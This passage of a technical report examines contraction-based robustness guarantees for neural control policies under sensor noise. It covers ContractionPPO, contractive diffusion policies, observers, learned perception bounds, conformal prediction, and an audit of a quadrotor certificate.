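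| Li and colleagues, pairs of states | 2 | Existing neural policy; neural metric | 5.8 hours | Digital loop, continuous update, invariant region |

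## Training policies to contract, and what the tests showed

A trained policy can fail verification because the verifier's bounds are too loose, the metric is unsuitable or the policy itself is faulty, and only a faulty policy needs retraining. The analyst can first search for a state that violates the contraction condition, for example by gradient ascent on the largest eigenvalue. If the search finds none, using smaller boxes may complete the proof. If it finds one, the policy may still satisfy the condition under another metric.

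The one-neuron policy with the extra neuron 0.02 tanh(200(y − 0.35)) shows that a real violation of contraction can have little effect. Small gaps grow only within 0.0035 of x = 0.35, and a run crosses this zone so quickly that they widen by less than 1 per cent. A metric that is 3.6 per cent larger to the right of the zone than to the left restores the rate of 1.24 on |x| ≤ 0.8, with a conversion factor of 1.02. On |x| ≤ 4, however, no metric can help because the one-neuron loop has three resting points there, so the analyst has to shrink the region or change the policy.

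Ordinary training does little to prevent such steep spots, because rewards and imitation errors depend on the commands, and changing a command by 0.02 barely affects them. Controlling the slopes requires including them in the training loss.

### Penalising violations

Sun and colleagues were the first to train a policy and a metric together. They draw random combinations of state, reference state and reference command, and compute the matrix C of the contraction inequality for each. This needs no simulated runs, because the inequality concerns one state at a time. To avoid computing eigenvalues, they use as the penalty the average of max(0, pᵀCp) over random unit vectors p, which is zero if C has no positive eigenvalue (the published formula has a minimum where it needs a maximum). This average can easily miss a violation. If a 10 × 10 matrix C has nine eigenvalues of −1 and one of 0.1, fewer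 than one random direction in 100,000 gives a positive value.

Minimising this penalty alone gave poor results. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, explain that improving the metric requires a stabilising policy, which in turn requires a good metric. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties that involve only the metric. The main one requires gaps to shrink on their own in directions the actuators cannot push.

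The loss must also control the size of the metric. The matrix C is proportional to M, so a network can make any violation look small by shrinking M. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) counters this with terms that limit the norm of M and penalise eigenvalues close to zero. Eigenvalue limits also affect the deviation bound. Cho and colleagues used Sun and colleagues' target rate of 0.5 and eigenvalue limits of 0.1 and 10. Even if a loop met these targets everywhere, the guarantee would still allow a lasting deviation of up to √(10/0.1)/0.5 = 20 times the disturbance.

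Sun and colleagues trained policies on 130,000 samples and compared them with policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their policies had lower total tracking errors than PPO's on all four main test systems, for example 0.66 against 0.74 for a planar drone and 0.77 against 1.42 for a nine-state quadrotor. Simulated runs also converged even though the contraction inequality failed at some states.

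A low penalty at the sampled states doesn't prove that the contraction inequality holds everywhere. A random state in |x| ≤ 0.8 has a 0.4 per cent chance of falling in the zone where the extra neuron makes gaps grow, so 130,000 samples would certainly reveal it. But the quadrotor's inequality has 21 inputs, and the same number of samples would almost certainly miss a zone that covers a tenth of the range of each input. Training on bounds from a sound verifier, as was done for the ten-state quadrotor, avoids this problem.

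The penalty also relies on an accurate model. Cho and colleagues tested Sun's method with dynamics a network had learned from data. On the planar drone, its accumulated tracking error was 29.6, against 12.7 for PPO, which does not use the learned model. On a real wheeled robot, for which they fitted a simple model to recorded runs, Sun's method failed to follow the path at all. The contraction inequality depends on the model's slopes, which can be wrong even when the model predicts the state's rate of change well.

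Their own method uses the metric only to define a reward, 1/(1 + eᵀMe), where e is the tracking error. This lowered the planar drone's error to 7.5, and the wheeled robot followed its path. They prove that a policy with the highest possible reward converges to the reference if some contracting policy exists, but reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find such a policy. Their theorem on model errors gives no useful limit because it divides the root of the summed squared errors over κ steps by κ instead of √κ, and this quotient goes to zero as κ grows for any bounded error.

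### Fitting a network to computed metrics

*Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* computes the metrics before training a network. The controller's command is always the reference command minus BᵀM times the tracking error, where B is the input matrix and M is the metric. The contraction inequality then contains the term −2MBBᵀM, which is quadratic in the unknown M. Multiplying the inequality by M⁻¹ on the left and right makes it convex in the scaled inverse of M. A semidefinite program can then find the metrics at the sampled states that minimise a bound on the lasting mean-square deviation. The procedure repeats this for several contraction rates and keeps the best result.

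It then trains a network to reproduce the computed matrices by outputting a triangular factor of each one. Training uses spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies the result by a chosen constant. This caps the network's slope and, because the tanh units are smooth, how fast the slope can change. The mean-square theorem for metrics that vary with the state requires such a cap.

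The test system was a simulated rocket with two states, angle of attack and pitch rate. From 1,000 sampled states, the procedure found a controller with a contraction rate of 0.10 and a steady-state error bound of 0.58. For a state estimator, the rate was 0.40 and the bound was 0.41. The simulated errors settled below these bounds. With a metric designed without regard to random noise, the estimator's predicted rate was much faster, at 6.1, but its simulated run diverged at about t = 5.8.

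The semidefinite programs enforce the inequality only at the sampled states, and no verifier checked whether the fitted network satisfies it. The bound of 0.58 covers only noise on the state, not sensor noise in the policy's input.

### Imitation error as one more disturbance

A network that copies a contracting controller imperfectly can still inherit a guarantee from it. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, treat the copying error as a disturbance. Let π* be a policy whose loop contracts at rate c and π the network that imitates it. Suppose that their commands differ by at most ε₀ + ε₁r, where r is the distance between the real run and the target run. If a unit of command changes the state's rate of change by at most L_u, and other disturbances add at most d, then in ordinary distance

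dr/dt ≤ −cr + L_u(ε₀ + ε₁r) + d.

The constant part of the error adds to the disturbance, and the part proportional to r reduces the contraction rate. In a general metric, the lasting deviation is at most

(L_uε₀ + d)/(c − L_uε₁√(m̄/m̲)) × √(m̄/m̲),

as long as the denominator is positive.

This gives the analyst another way to handle a policy that fails its own contraction test, and the calculation does not use the extra neuron's slope. The policy with the extra neuron never differs from the one-neuron policy by more than 0.02, so its noise-free run stays within 0.02/1.24 = 0.016 of the one-neuron policy's noise-free run from the same state. With sensor errors of up to 0.1, the total disturbance is 0.4 + 0.02, and the bound on the deviation from the one-neuron policy's noise-free run rises only from 0.32 to 0.34.

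An error that grows with distance is more harmful because it lowers the contraction rate. With c = 1.24, L_u = 1 and ε₁ = 0.3, the rate falls to 0.94 in ordinary distance and to 0.04 in a metric with √(m̄/m̲) = 4. Errors in a fitted metric have this effect in the rocket controller, which multiplies the metric by the tracking error. If the metric is wrong by at most ε, the rate falls by ‖B‖²ε√(m̄/m̲). The rocket networks had prediction errors of up to 0.08. If the metric had an error of that size, the control rate of 0.10 would stay positive only if ‖B‖²√(m̄/m̲) were below 1.25.

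Tsukamoto and colleagues write that the error limits can be "empirically guaranteed", because networks tend to generalise to data similar to their training data. A test set measures the error only at its own samples, so a proof requires a verifier to bound the difference between the two policies over the whole region, including readings shifted by sensor noise. This is often easier than verifying contraction directly, because it involves only the networks' outputs, not their slopes.

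### ContractionPPO

*ContractionPPO*, published in March 2026, uses a contraction penalty to train a policy for a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot that has to do a handstand on a moving platform. The policy network takes the joint configuration as input and outputs target joint positions, which a simple feedback loop converts into motor torques 200 times a second. A second network, the "contraction layer", maps the robot's full state in the simulator to a triangular matrix Θ, which gives the metric M = ΘᵀΘ. Only training uses the metric, so the real robot runs the policy without it.

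Let e be the difference between the robot's state and its target state, and let V = eᵀMe. The training loss adds to PPO's own terms 0.01 times

max(0, V̇/V + α + ε),

which is zero when V shrinks at a relative rate of at least α + ε. Further penalties keep the eigenvalues of M between two limits. Training with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel took about two hours.

This penalty is weaker than the contraction condition because it tests only one direction, e, at each visited state, whereas contraction requires gaps in every direction to shrink. The target state also includes joint positions that the policy outputs, so V partly measures how well the motors follow the policy's commands.

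The paper's main theorem is meant to fill this gap. It assumes smooth dynamics, which is doubtful for a robot whose feet strike and leave the ground. It also assumes that the policy's slope is at most L_π and the metric's at most L_M. The remaining assumptions are upper limits f̄ on the uncontrolled motion, B̄ on the input matrix, ū on the commands and J̄_h on the slope of the map from state to sensor reading. According to the theorem, the loop contracts throughout the region explored in training if

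C_f + C_B + C_BJ L_π J̄_h + (L_M/√m̲)(f̄ + B̄ū) < α.

The first two constants measure how much the uncontrolled dynamics and changes in the input matrix can stretch or shrink a gap. C_BJ measures the effect of the commands.

This condition cannot be right, because a higher target rate α makes it easier to satisfy. For a system that never moves, dx/dt = 0 with M = 1, every term on the left is zero. The condition therefore holds for every positive α, even though the gap between two runs never shrinks. The proof mistakenly turns the term +αM of the contraction inequality into −α. With the correct sign, a sum of non-negative terms would have to be negative, which is impossible. The sum discards the direction of the feedback, as a Lipschitz constant does.

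A second theorem, on disturbances, follows the standard theory and is essentially correct if the contraction inequality holds on a region that no run leaves. But its printed bound is too small by a factor of two. In this paper α is the rate at which the squared distance V shrinks, so the distance shrinks at α/2. The lasting deviation is therefore at most (2d/α)√(m̄/m̲), rather than the printed (d/α)√(m̄/m̲). For example, in the loop dx/dt = −x + d, α is 2 and the printed bound is d/2, but the state settles at d.

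The researchers report no values for α, L_π or any other constant in the theorem for the trained networks. They apply spectral normalisation to both networks, but do not state the resulting slope limits. They did not check the contraction inequality over any region, and they assume that runs stay in the region explored in training. Without the theorem's constants, an engineer can't calculate a deviation bound for this robot. Cho and colleagues identify another gap in methods that add a contraction penalty to PPO, saying that nobody has shown that maximising the combined reward produces a contracting policy.

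The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. In simulation, the researchers compared ContractionPPO with ordinary PPO and two other learned controllers: RMA, which adapts to changes in terrain and load, and TumblerNet, which teaches four-legged robots to move on two legs. They ran 2,500 episodes per method with five kinds of platform motion. The failure rates in the paper's text don't match those in its results table.

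| Method | Failure rate in the table | Failure rate in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
| RMA | 20% | 38% |
| PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with fixed metric M = I | 100% | Not given |

ContractionPPO fails least often in both versions. The run with a fixed metric suggests that the learned metric matters, although an unsuitable fixed metric may have disrupted training. The run also suggests that the penalty influenced the policy, which is unclear from the printed loss function because it lists the penalty as a function of the metric network's weights alone.

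On the real robot, ContractionPPO kept the handstand within a circle of radius 0.8 metres, but the other three controllers did not. The robot also stayed within the circle under ContractionPPO in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which were not part of the training. The researchers do not report how many trials they ran, and they tested only ContractionPPO in the wind. They also used the method to stabilise a humanoid robot on a moving platform.

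Staying inside a circle is evidence of good balance but not of contraction, since two runs could remain up to 1.6 metres apart without leaving it. To test contraction, the researchers could have started runs from different positions under the same platform motion and measured whether they converged. The wind tests also do not show how far sensor errors would move the robot, because wind is process noise. Measuring that would require adding recorded sensor errors to the policy's readings and comparing the run with an undisturbed one.

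### Diffusion policies that contract while choosing an action

A diffusion policy can contract in a different sense. Because it refines random noise into an action, two random starts can lead to different actions in the same state. Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, add a penalty meant to bring these actions closer together. They describe the refinement by

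da/dt = f(t)a + h(t)ε(a, s, t),

where a is the action, s the robot's state and ε the trained network. During refinement s stays fixed. The penalty pushes the slope of the right-hand side with respect to a towards negative values. To keep this cheap, it either estimates the slope matrix's largest eigenvalue with three or four steps of power iteration or uses a matrix norm.

The published condition has the wrong sign for the direction in which the sampler runs. Refinement goes from t = 1, where the action is pure noise, back to t = 0, so gaps between actions shrink when the slope is positive. For example, if the training data contain only the action 0, an exact sampler with the usual noise schedule brings every random start to 0, and the slope is positive throughout. The reported improvement in the policies therefore can't confirm the stated theory.

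Policies trained to contract averaged 65.7 on a set of offline reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 61.2 for the best earlier method. On imitation tasks, their average success rate was 0.90, compared with 0.88, a difference well within the reported spread. The gains were larger when the policies trained on only a tenth of the data. On a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task, the policy solved three of four tasks.

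The sampling process can contract even when the robot's motion does not. For example, a sampler that always ends at the action +4 tanh(y) contracts perfectly, because the random start has no effect on the result, but this policy drives the state of the running example away from zero. Sensor noise changes the state s that the sampler receives, and Abyaneh and colleagues leave the policy's sensitivity to s for future work.

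### The cost of limiting slopes

Other methods directly penalise a policy's sensitivity to its input. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) penalise differences between the actions chosen in states that could follow the same previous state. In a test, a simulated hopping robot's command oscillation fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on their scale, while its average return rose from 3,330 to 3,478. A walking robot's commands also became smoother, and its return fell by only about 1 per cent. Kwak and Hwang warn that a single slope limit for all states can exclude the best policy.

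Limiting a policy's slope can make it unable to balance some sticks. If a stick is modelled as a weight at the top of a light rod L metres long, gravity accelerates its angle near upright by 9.8/L times the angle, in radians and seconds. The controller's opposing acceleration must increase more steeply with the angle, so its slope must exceed 9.8 for a 1-metre rod and 49 for a 20-centimetre rod. A policy with a slope limit of 20 can balance the long rod but not the short one, however it is trained.

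The short rod is also harder to protect from sensor noise. With a slope of 60, a constant error of 1 degree in the measured angle tilts the long rod by 1.2 degrees and the short one by 5.5. Lowering the slope to 50 would make the policy less sensitive to its input, but in the linear model the same error would then tilt the short rod by 50 degrees. In practice, the rod would probably fall. A penalty on L_π alone can therefore increase the deviation it is meant to reduce.

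Training on the deviation bound itself makes more sense, because the bound includes both the noise gain and the contraction rate. Tsukamoto and colleagues suggest adding their mean-square bound, (C/(2c))(m̄/m̲), to the training loss. They treat the noise intensity C as fixed, which suits process noise. For sensor noise, the training program has to recompute C as the policy's slope changes. Otherwise, higher gains keep lowering the loss.

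## When the policy acts on an estimate or an image

On most robots, a filter smooths the sensor readings before the policy receives them, or a second neural network extracts positions from a camera image. The error in the policy's input then persists over many readings and often depends on the state, so the bounds for independent errors don't apply directly.

### A contracting observer

An observer estimates the state by running a model of the system and correcting it with measurements. For the running example, let z be the estimate, y the measured state and g the observer gain:

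dz/dt = z + u + g(y − z).

The observer receives the same command u as the system. With a perfect sensor, the true state z = x is a solution of this equation. If the observer contracts, all its other solutions converge to the true state. Pham and colleagues use this argument for nonlinear observers with linear measurements.

With a noisy sensor, y = x + v. Subtracting dx/dt = x + u gives the equation for the estimation error e = z − x:

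de/dt = −(g − 1)e + gv.

The command cancels, as long as the actuator delivers what the policy commands. An old error decays at rate g − 1, but new noise enters multiplied by g. If the sensor error never exceeds v̄, the lasting estimation error is at most gv̄/(g − 1). Under white sensor noise of strength σ, the stochastic contraction theorem gives the exact variance, because the equation is linear:

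g²σ²/(2(g − 1)).

For g = 2, the observer contracts at rate 1 and the variance is 2σ². For g = 6, old errors decay five times as fast, but the variance rises to 3.6σ². The formula is the same as for a linear policy's gain, so the variance is again smallest at a gain of 2, and process noise again raises the best gain. The estimation bound in *Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation* shows the same trade-off for nonlinear systems. It has separate terms for process noise and sensor noise, and the sensor-noise term grows with the square of a limit on the observer gain.

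### Estimate or raw measurement

Suppose that the policy now reads the estimate, so u = −4 tanh(z). Near zero, dx/dt ≈ −3x − 4e. Solving this together with the equation for e gives the long-run variance of the state:

8g²σ²/(3(g − 1)(g + 2)).

If the policy reads the raw measurement instead, the variance is 8σ²/3. The table compares the two cases. The command column assumes an independent error with standard deviation 0.1 every 0.01 units of time, and the last column assumes a sensor that always reads 0.1 too low.

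| Policy input | State variance under white noise | Standard deviation of the command | Deviation under constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurement | 2.67σ² | 0.40 | 0.133 |
| Estimate, g = 2 | 2.67σ² | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Estimate, g = 6 | 2.40σ² | 0.062 | 0.160 |

The observer lowers the variance of the state by only 11 per cent, even at the best gain, g = 4, because the system already averages out fast errors in the command. It also amplifies constant offsets. Its model is unstable, so an offset of 0.1 becomes an estimation error of 0.1g/(g − 1).

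The observer does make the command fluctuate far less, which also helps when the noise is strong. Independent errors of standard deviation 3.5 destabilise the loop at zero if they reach the policy directly, but an observer with g = 2 reduces the error to about 0.5, and the loop is stable again. An observer can also estimate states that no sensor measures, such as a speed when the sensor gives only positions.

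### Chaining the two bounds

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, proved that an engineer can design the policy and the observer separately. They assume that the loop contracts at rate c when the policy reads the true state, and that the observer contracts at rate c_O for every command and measurement. The observer's model must also be exact. Let r be the state's distance from the resting point and q the size of the estimation error. Then

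dr/dt ≤ −cr + ℓq, with q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−c_O t),

and solving this gives

r(t) ≤ r(0)e^(−ct) + ℓq(0)(e^(−c_O t) − e^(−ct))/(c − c_O).

The last term rises from zero, peaks and then decays. In the running example with c = 1.24 and an initial estimation error of 0.2, its peak is 0.26 for g = 2 and 0.10 for g = 6. The theorem assumes contraction everywhere, so applying it here also requires checking that the runs stay in |x| ≤ 0.8.

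The theorem has no sensor noise, but the same chain of inequalities covers it, with r now the deviation from the noise-free run. The observer limits q to gv̄/(g − 1), and the policy's loop multiplies this by at most ℓ/c. The lasting deviation is therefore at most

(ℓ/c) × (g/(g − 1)) × v̄.

With v̄ = 0.1, this is 0.65 for g = 2 and 0.39 for g = 6, compared with 0.32 for the raw measurement. The runs stay in the region. Even if the estimate is 0.2 too low at x = 0.8, the state moves inward at a speed of 1.35. If the policy's loop and the observer contract in metrics other than ordinary distance, each stage adds its own conversion factor.

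The chained bound is looser for random noise. Estimation errors persist over time, so we have to use the finite-variance bound, which does not account for cancellation. For σ = 0.01 and g = 2, it gives an RMS deviation of at most (4/1.24) × 0.014 = 0.046, compared with 0.025 for the raw measurement. The true fluctuation near zero is 0.016 in both cases.

Pham and colleagues instead treat the estimation error and the state as one contracting system. This requires the loop to contract with the policy's slope taken at the estimate as well as at the true state. Even if the rate of 1.24 held at the estimate, the combined rate would be only 0.32 and the RMS bound 0.063. The theorem of Gokhale and colleagues does not require the combined system to contract.

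### When the error depends on where the controller goes

So far, the estimation error has been independent of the state, but an error in the observer's model makes it depend on the state. If the observer assumes that the uncontrolled state grows at rate 1.1 instead of 1, the equation for e gains a term 0.1x, so the estimate gets worse as the state moves away from zero. Camera errors similarly grow as the robot moves away from where its training images were taken.

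Suppose that the sensor error is at most v̄ on the noise-free path and grows by at most p per unit of distance from it. Then

dr/dt ≤ −cr + ℓq,
dq/dt ≤ −(g − 1)q + g(v̄ + pr).

A larger deviation now makes the measurement worse, which makes the estimate worse, which increases the deviation further. The two inequalities give a lasting bound only if

ℓgp < c(g − 1).

This is a small-gain condition, which requires the product of the two amplifications around the loop to be below 1. If it holds, the lasting deviation is at most the earlier bound divided by 1 − ℓgp/(c(g − 1)). With c = 1.24 and g = 6, the condition requires p to be below 0.26. For v̄ = 0.05, raising p from zero to 0.1 increases the bound from 0.19 to 0.32.

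Near zero, where c = 3, the condition is exact. A sensor that always reads (1 − p)x makes the loop unstable at p = 0.375 for g = 2 and at p = 0.625 for g = 6. A policy that reads the same sensor directly is stable up to p = 0.75, so an observer can make a loop less tolerant of errors that depend on the state.

### Accurate perception with the wrong slope

An observer can also use a learned measurement map h, which predicts the sensor reading y from the estimated state z. The correction is then g(y − h(z)), and the slope of h enters the observer's contraction condition. Acharya and Fleck (2026), in *Geometry–Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning-Enabled Observers*, point out that the accuracy of h does not limit its slope.

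For example, suppose the sensor outputs h(x) = x − 0.02 tanh(200(x − 0.35)) and the observer uses the same h. The output is always within 0.02 of x, but the slope of h at x = 0.35 is −3. With g = 2, small estimation errors there grow at rate 7.

Acharya and Fleck looked for this effect in YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They shifted and rescaled real images by known amounts and computed how one observer update would change a small estimation error. Seven of the 14 cases met the accuracy limits. In all 14, the update stretched errors in some direction, by factors between 2.8 and 47, and no choice of a single gain made it contract.

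The two states in each case were only about 0.004 apart, while the accuracy limits allowed errors of 0.02 in position and 0.15 in logarithmic scale. Over such short distances, the detector's error can easily vary more than the state does, but the estimation error need not become large. In the example with the tanh term, the error of h changes the correction by at most g × 0.04, so the lasting estimation error is at most 0.08 for g = 2. Treating the perception error as a bounded disturbance can therefore give a useful guarantee even when a test of the observer's slopes finds no contraction. Acharya and Fleck did not test whether a tracker would fail.

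### Planning from images

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, built a method on this idea. They train a perception module, a network that takes an image and returns the part of the state visible in it. For a simulated car, this is the position and heading, and the observer infers the speed over time. The observer compares the perceived position and heading with its own estimates, so the contraction condition doesn't depend on the network's slope with respect to the state, and the network's error is treated only as a disturbance.

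The next step is to bound that error over a trusted domain, the set of states and surroundings that the training data cover. Image noise contributes at most its size times the network's Lipschitz constant. For the learning error, Chou and colleagues offer three bounds:

- a single constant for the whole domain, which is loose if the error has spikes
- the error at a training sample plus a Lipschitz constant L_p times the distance to that sample, which grows with the deviation from the plan
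- the worst training error inside the tube plus a fixed margin for the gaps between samples.

They then propagate the error through one metric for the observer and another for the controller. The resulting inequalities have the same form as the pair for r and q. When they use the bound that grows with the deviation, the estimation error depends on the tracking error, and the small-gain condition applies. Their plans are finite, so a bound exists even if the condition fails, but that bound grows exponentially with plan length.

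Their controller, which is not a neural policy, solves at each moment for the smallest feedback command that makes the loop contract. Many other commands would also make it contract, and Chou and colleagues count only the distance from the actual command to the nearest one that does. This gives a smaller constant than the usual noise gain. For a neural policy, an analyst can use ℓ in place of this constant.

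The planner builds a tree of possible motions and adds a motion only if it meets three conditions. All states in the motion's tube must be safe and lie where the perception bound holds and the controller contracts. The possible estimates must lie where both the controller and the observer contract. The errors must stay within the range for which the constants were computed.

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three systems. The table shows how many runs left the computed tubes under the full method, a planner that ignored the validity checks, and a planner that assumed perfect knowledge of the state.

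| System | Images | Runs | Full method | No validity checks | Perfect state assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 states | 48 × 48, colour and depth | 150 | 0 | 90 (tracking), 101 (estimation) | 60 (tracking) |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 states | 48 × 48, colour | 150 | 0 | 61 (tracking), 76 (estimation) | 142 (tracking) |
| Robot arm with held object, 17 states | 80 × 80, colour | 100 | 0 | 0 (tracking), 44 (estimation) | Not tested |

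The arm had to determine the orientation of a rubber duck in its grip to within 0.1 radians. It succeeded in all 100 runs with the full method, in 79 without the validity checks, and in 7 when it stayed still. Moving to where the perception error is small therefore improved the estimate. The quadrotor and arm images contained no noise. Also, 150 runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 2 per cent.

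For the car, estimation can account for most of the bound. The controller contracts at rate 2.5 and the observer at rate 0.6. With perfect perception, model errors of up to 0.05 alone allow a lasting deviation of about 1.04 in ordinary distance. Of this, 0.08 comes from their direct effect on the state and 0.96 from their effect on the estimate.

### Why a sampled error bound makes the guarantee statistical

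A verifier can bound a policy over a whole region because it has the network's formula, but nobody has a formula that gives a camera's image at every state. The perception error is therefore known only at states where someone took an image. Bounding it at the states in between requires a Lipschitz constant, which also has to be estimated from samples.

Suppose a perception module in the running example has an error of at most 0.02, except in one state in a thousand, where glare raises it to 0.5. A set of 1,000 random images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no glare. In that case, the analyst would use v̄ = 0.02 and report a deviation of at most 0.065 for a policy that reads the module's output directly. The contraction calculation would be correct, but the bound would hold only on runs without glare.

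Chou and colleagues prove their method correct under the assumption that all the estimated constants are valid. They estimate the constants with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the likely maximum. The estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so the method gives no exact confidence level for a finite dataset.

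### Perception bounds since 2022

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of calibration scores and does not need infinitely many samples. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) adapts it to errors that vary with the state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions.

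The method records complete runs of the closed loop and divides the state space into regions. Each run's score for a region is its largest perception error there. The conformal bound for region i holds throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − αᵢ, where αᵢ is the failure probability allowed for that region. By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the sum of the αᵢ. A worst-case reachability program then computes every state the system can reach under these bounds. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run counts as one sample.

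Bounding the perception error separately in each region can give a much tighter bound on the deviation. If the error in the running example is at most 0.02 for |x| ≤ 0.3 and 0.1 elsewhere, a run that starts in the inner region stays there and deviates by at most 4 × 0.02/2.66 = 0.03, compared with 0.15 if 0.1 is used everywhere. Regional bounds require more data, however. With α = 0.05 divided equally among five regions, each region needs at least 99 runs that visit it. The analyst must also choose the regions using separate data, because regions fitted to the calibration runs would make the errors there look too small.

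Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated mountain car with a camera and a neural controller, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) and a conventional controller. For both cars, the reachable sets were much smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds varied with time instead of state. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a similar division for robots that follow a leader by camera, because their perception errors grow towards the edge of the field of view.

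*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the observer's output to bound the estimation error at all sampling times of a run simultaneously. If this bound is 0.05 and also covers the moments between samples, the policy in the running example deviates by at most 4 × 0.05/1.24 = 0.16. No separate small-gain condition is needed, because the calibration runs already include the feedback between the controller and the estimate. For the same reason, the bound applies only to the policy that produced those runs, and a retrained policy needs new calibration runs. Calibration also requires the true states, which the robot can't observe.

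Another approach replaces the camera with a model that a verifier can handle. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains a generative network to produce an image from a state and random inputs. The verifier covers all values of the random inputs but only a sample of initial states, so the result is again partly statistical. The result also applies only to images the generator can produce, and Geng and colleagues note that it is still unclear how well such generators represent the real environment.

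## Judging what a certificate guarantees

The phrase "certified robust" can refer to a contraction proof that ignores noise, a worst-case bound on the deviation or a statistical bound from recorded runs. To find out what a particular claim is worth, a reviewer can ask these questions in order:

1. Which closed loop does the certificate describe?
2. On which region does that loop contract, in which metric and at what rate?
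3. Which constants did the analyst prove, and which did the analyst estimate from samples?
4. Which errors does the noise model allow?
5. For how long does the guarantee hold, and with what probability?
6. Does the resulting radius fit inside the region?

The control loop in a proof can differ from the one in the machine even when both contain the same network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found such a mismatch in a public test problem in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. In the specification, the command to brake always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the same command lowered a target speed, which a second controller tried to reach. If the car was moving at 10 with a target of 20, "braking" reduced the target to 15 and the car accelerated. A proof based on the specification would not have covered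 the simulated car. For a robot, the reviewer should check that the loop in the proof includes the filter on the sensor readings, the limits of the actuators and the time between updates.

A deviation bound requires the region, metric and rate together. If any constant is estimated by sampling, the whole result is statistical, however rigorous the other steps are. The bound also depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π, which is easy to overlook because a contraction proof doesn't need it.

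The noise model determines what kind of guarantee is possible. For the one-neuron controller, the limit of 0.32 holds for all time, provided no error exceeds 0.1. If the errors are instead independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the radius of 0.37 holds for one hour with probability 0.999. In both cases, the region must contain every point within the radius of the noise-free run. If that run comes within 0.2 of the region's edge, a radius of 0.3 is too large, however wide the region is.

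### An audit of the quadrotor certificate

The largest contraction certificate for a neural policy discussed so far is for the ten-state quadrotor in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. The paper does not treat sensor noise, so the calculation below, which substitutes the published constants into the bound for a bounded disturbance, is this report's own. The table compares the calculation's inputs with those for the one-neuron controller.

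| Question | One-neuron controller | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Exact model, force up to 4 | Exact model, unlimited commands |
| Narrowest half-width of the region | 0.8 | π/8, or 0.39 |
| Metric eigenvalues | 1 | Between 1 and 50 |
| Contraction rate | 1.24 | 0.1 |
| L_π | 4 | Not reported |
| Sensor errors | Up to 0.1 | None |
| Deviation allowed per unit of disturbance | 0.81 | 71 |

The last entry is √50/0.1, or about 71. The quadrotor's commands directly set the rates of change of its thrust and three angles, so the input matrix is constant and has norm 1. Sensor errors of at most v̄ therefore act as a disturbance of at most L_π·v̄. The region is narrowest in roll and pitch, which are limited to within π/8 radians of zero. To keep the deviation within that distance, L_π·v̄ must be below about 0.0055.

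Although the paper gives no value for L_π, the contraction rate implies a lower limit. At hover, the real parts of the Jacobian's ten eigenvalues are all at most −0.1, so they add up to at most −1. Their sum equals the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. The model has no air drag, so the six diagonal entries for position and velocity are zero, and the four that depend on the policy must add up to at most −1. At least one of these is −0.25 or lower, which means that L_π is at least 0.25. The bound therefore can't cover sensor errors above 0.022. That is about 2 centimetres if the whole error is in position, or 1.3 degrees if it is in an angle. If L_π is 5, the limit is about a millimetre. (These figures combine metres, metres per second and radians into one length, so a different choice of units would change them.)

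The limit of 0.0055 applies to hovering at the centre of the region. A reference path that banks by 10 degrees leaves only 12.5 degrees before the edge, which lowers the limit to 0.0031. A five-second flight that starts exactly on its reference builds up only 39 per cent of the lasting deviation, so the limit for hovering rises to 0.014.

The result assumes the worst case, in which the error always pushes in the most harmful direction, the loop contracts everywhere at its slowest certified rate, and the metric is as unfavourable as its limits allow. Observed deviations may be far smaller, and a quadrotor with larger sensor errors may never leave the region. To tighten the bound, the designers could report L_π and the largest eigenvalue of BᵀMB, where B is the input matrix. This eigenvalue can replace the 50 because sensor noise enters only through the commands. They could also train for a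 better trade-off between rate and metric. Doubling the rate would double the allowance, as would reducing the metric's upper limit from 50 to 12.5.

### Failures that a correct proof does not exclude

A proof can be correct and still rest on an assumption that does not hold for the machine. The reviewer then needs to know whether the certificate has enough margin to cover the difference.

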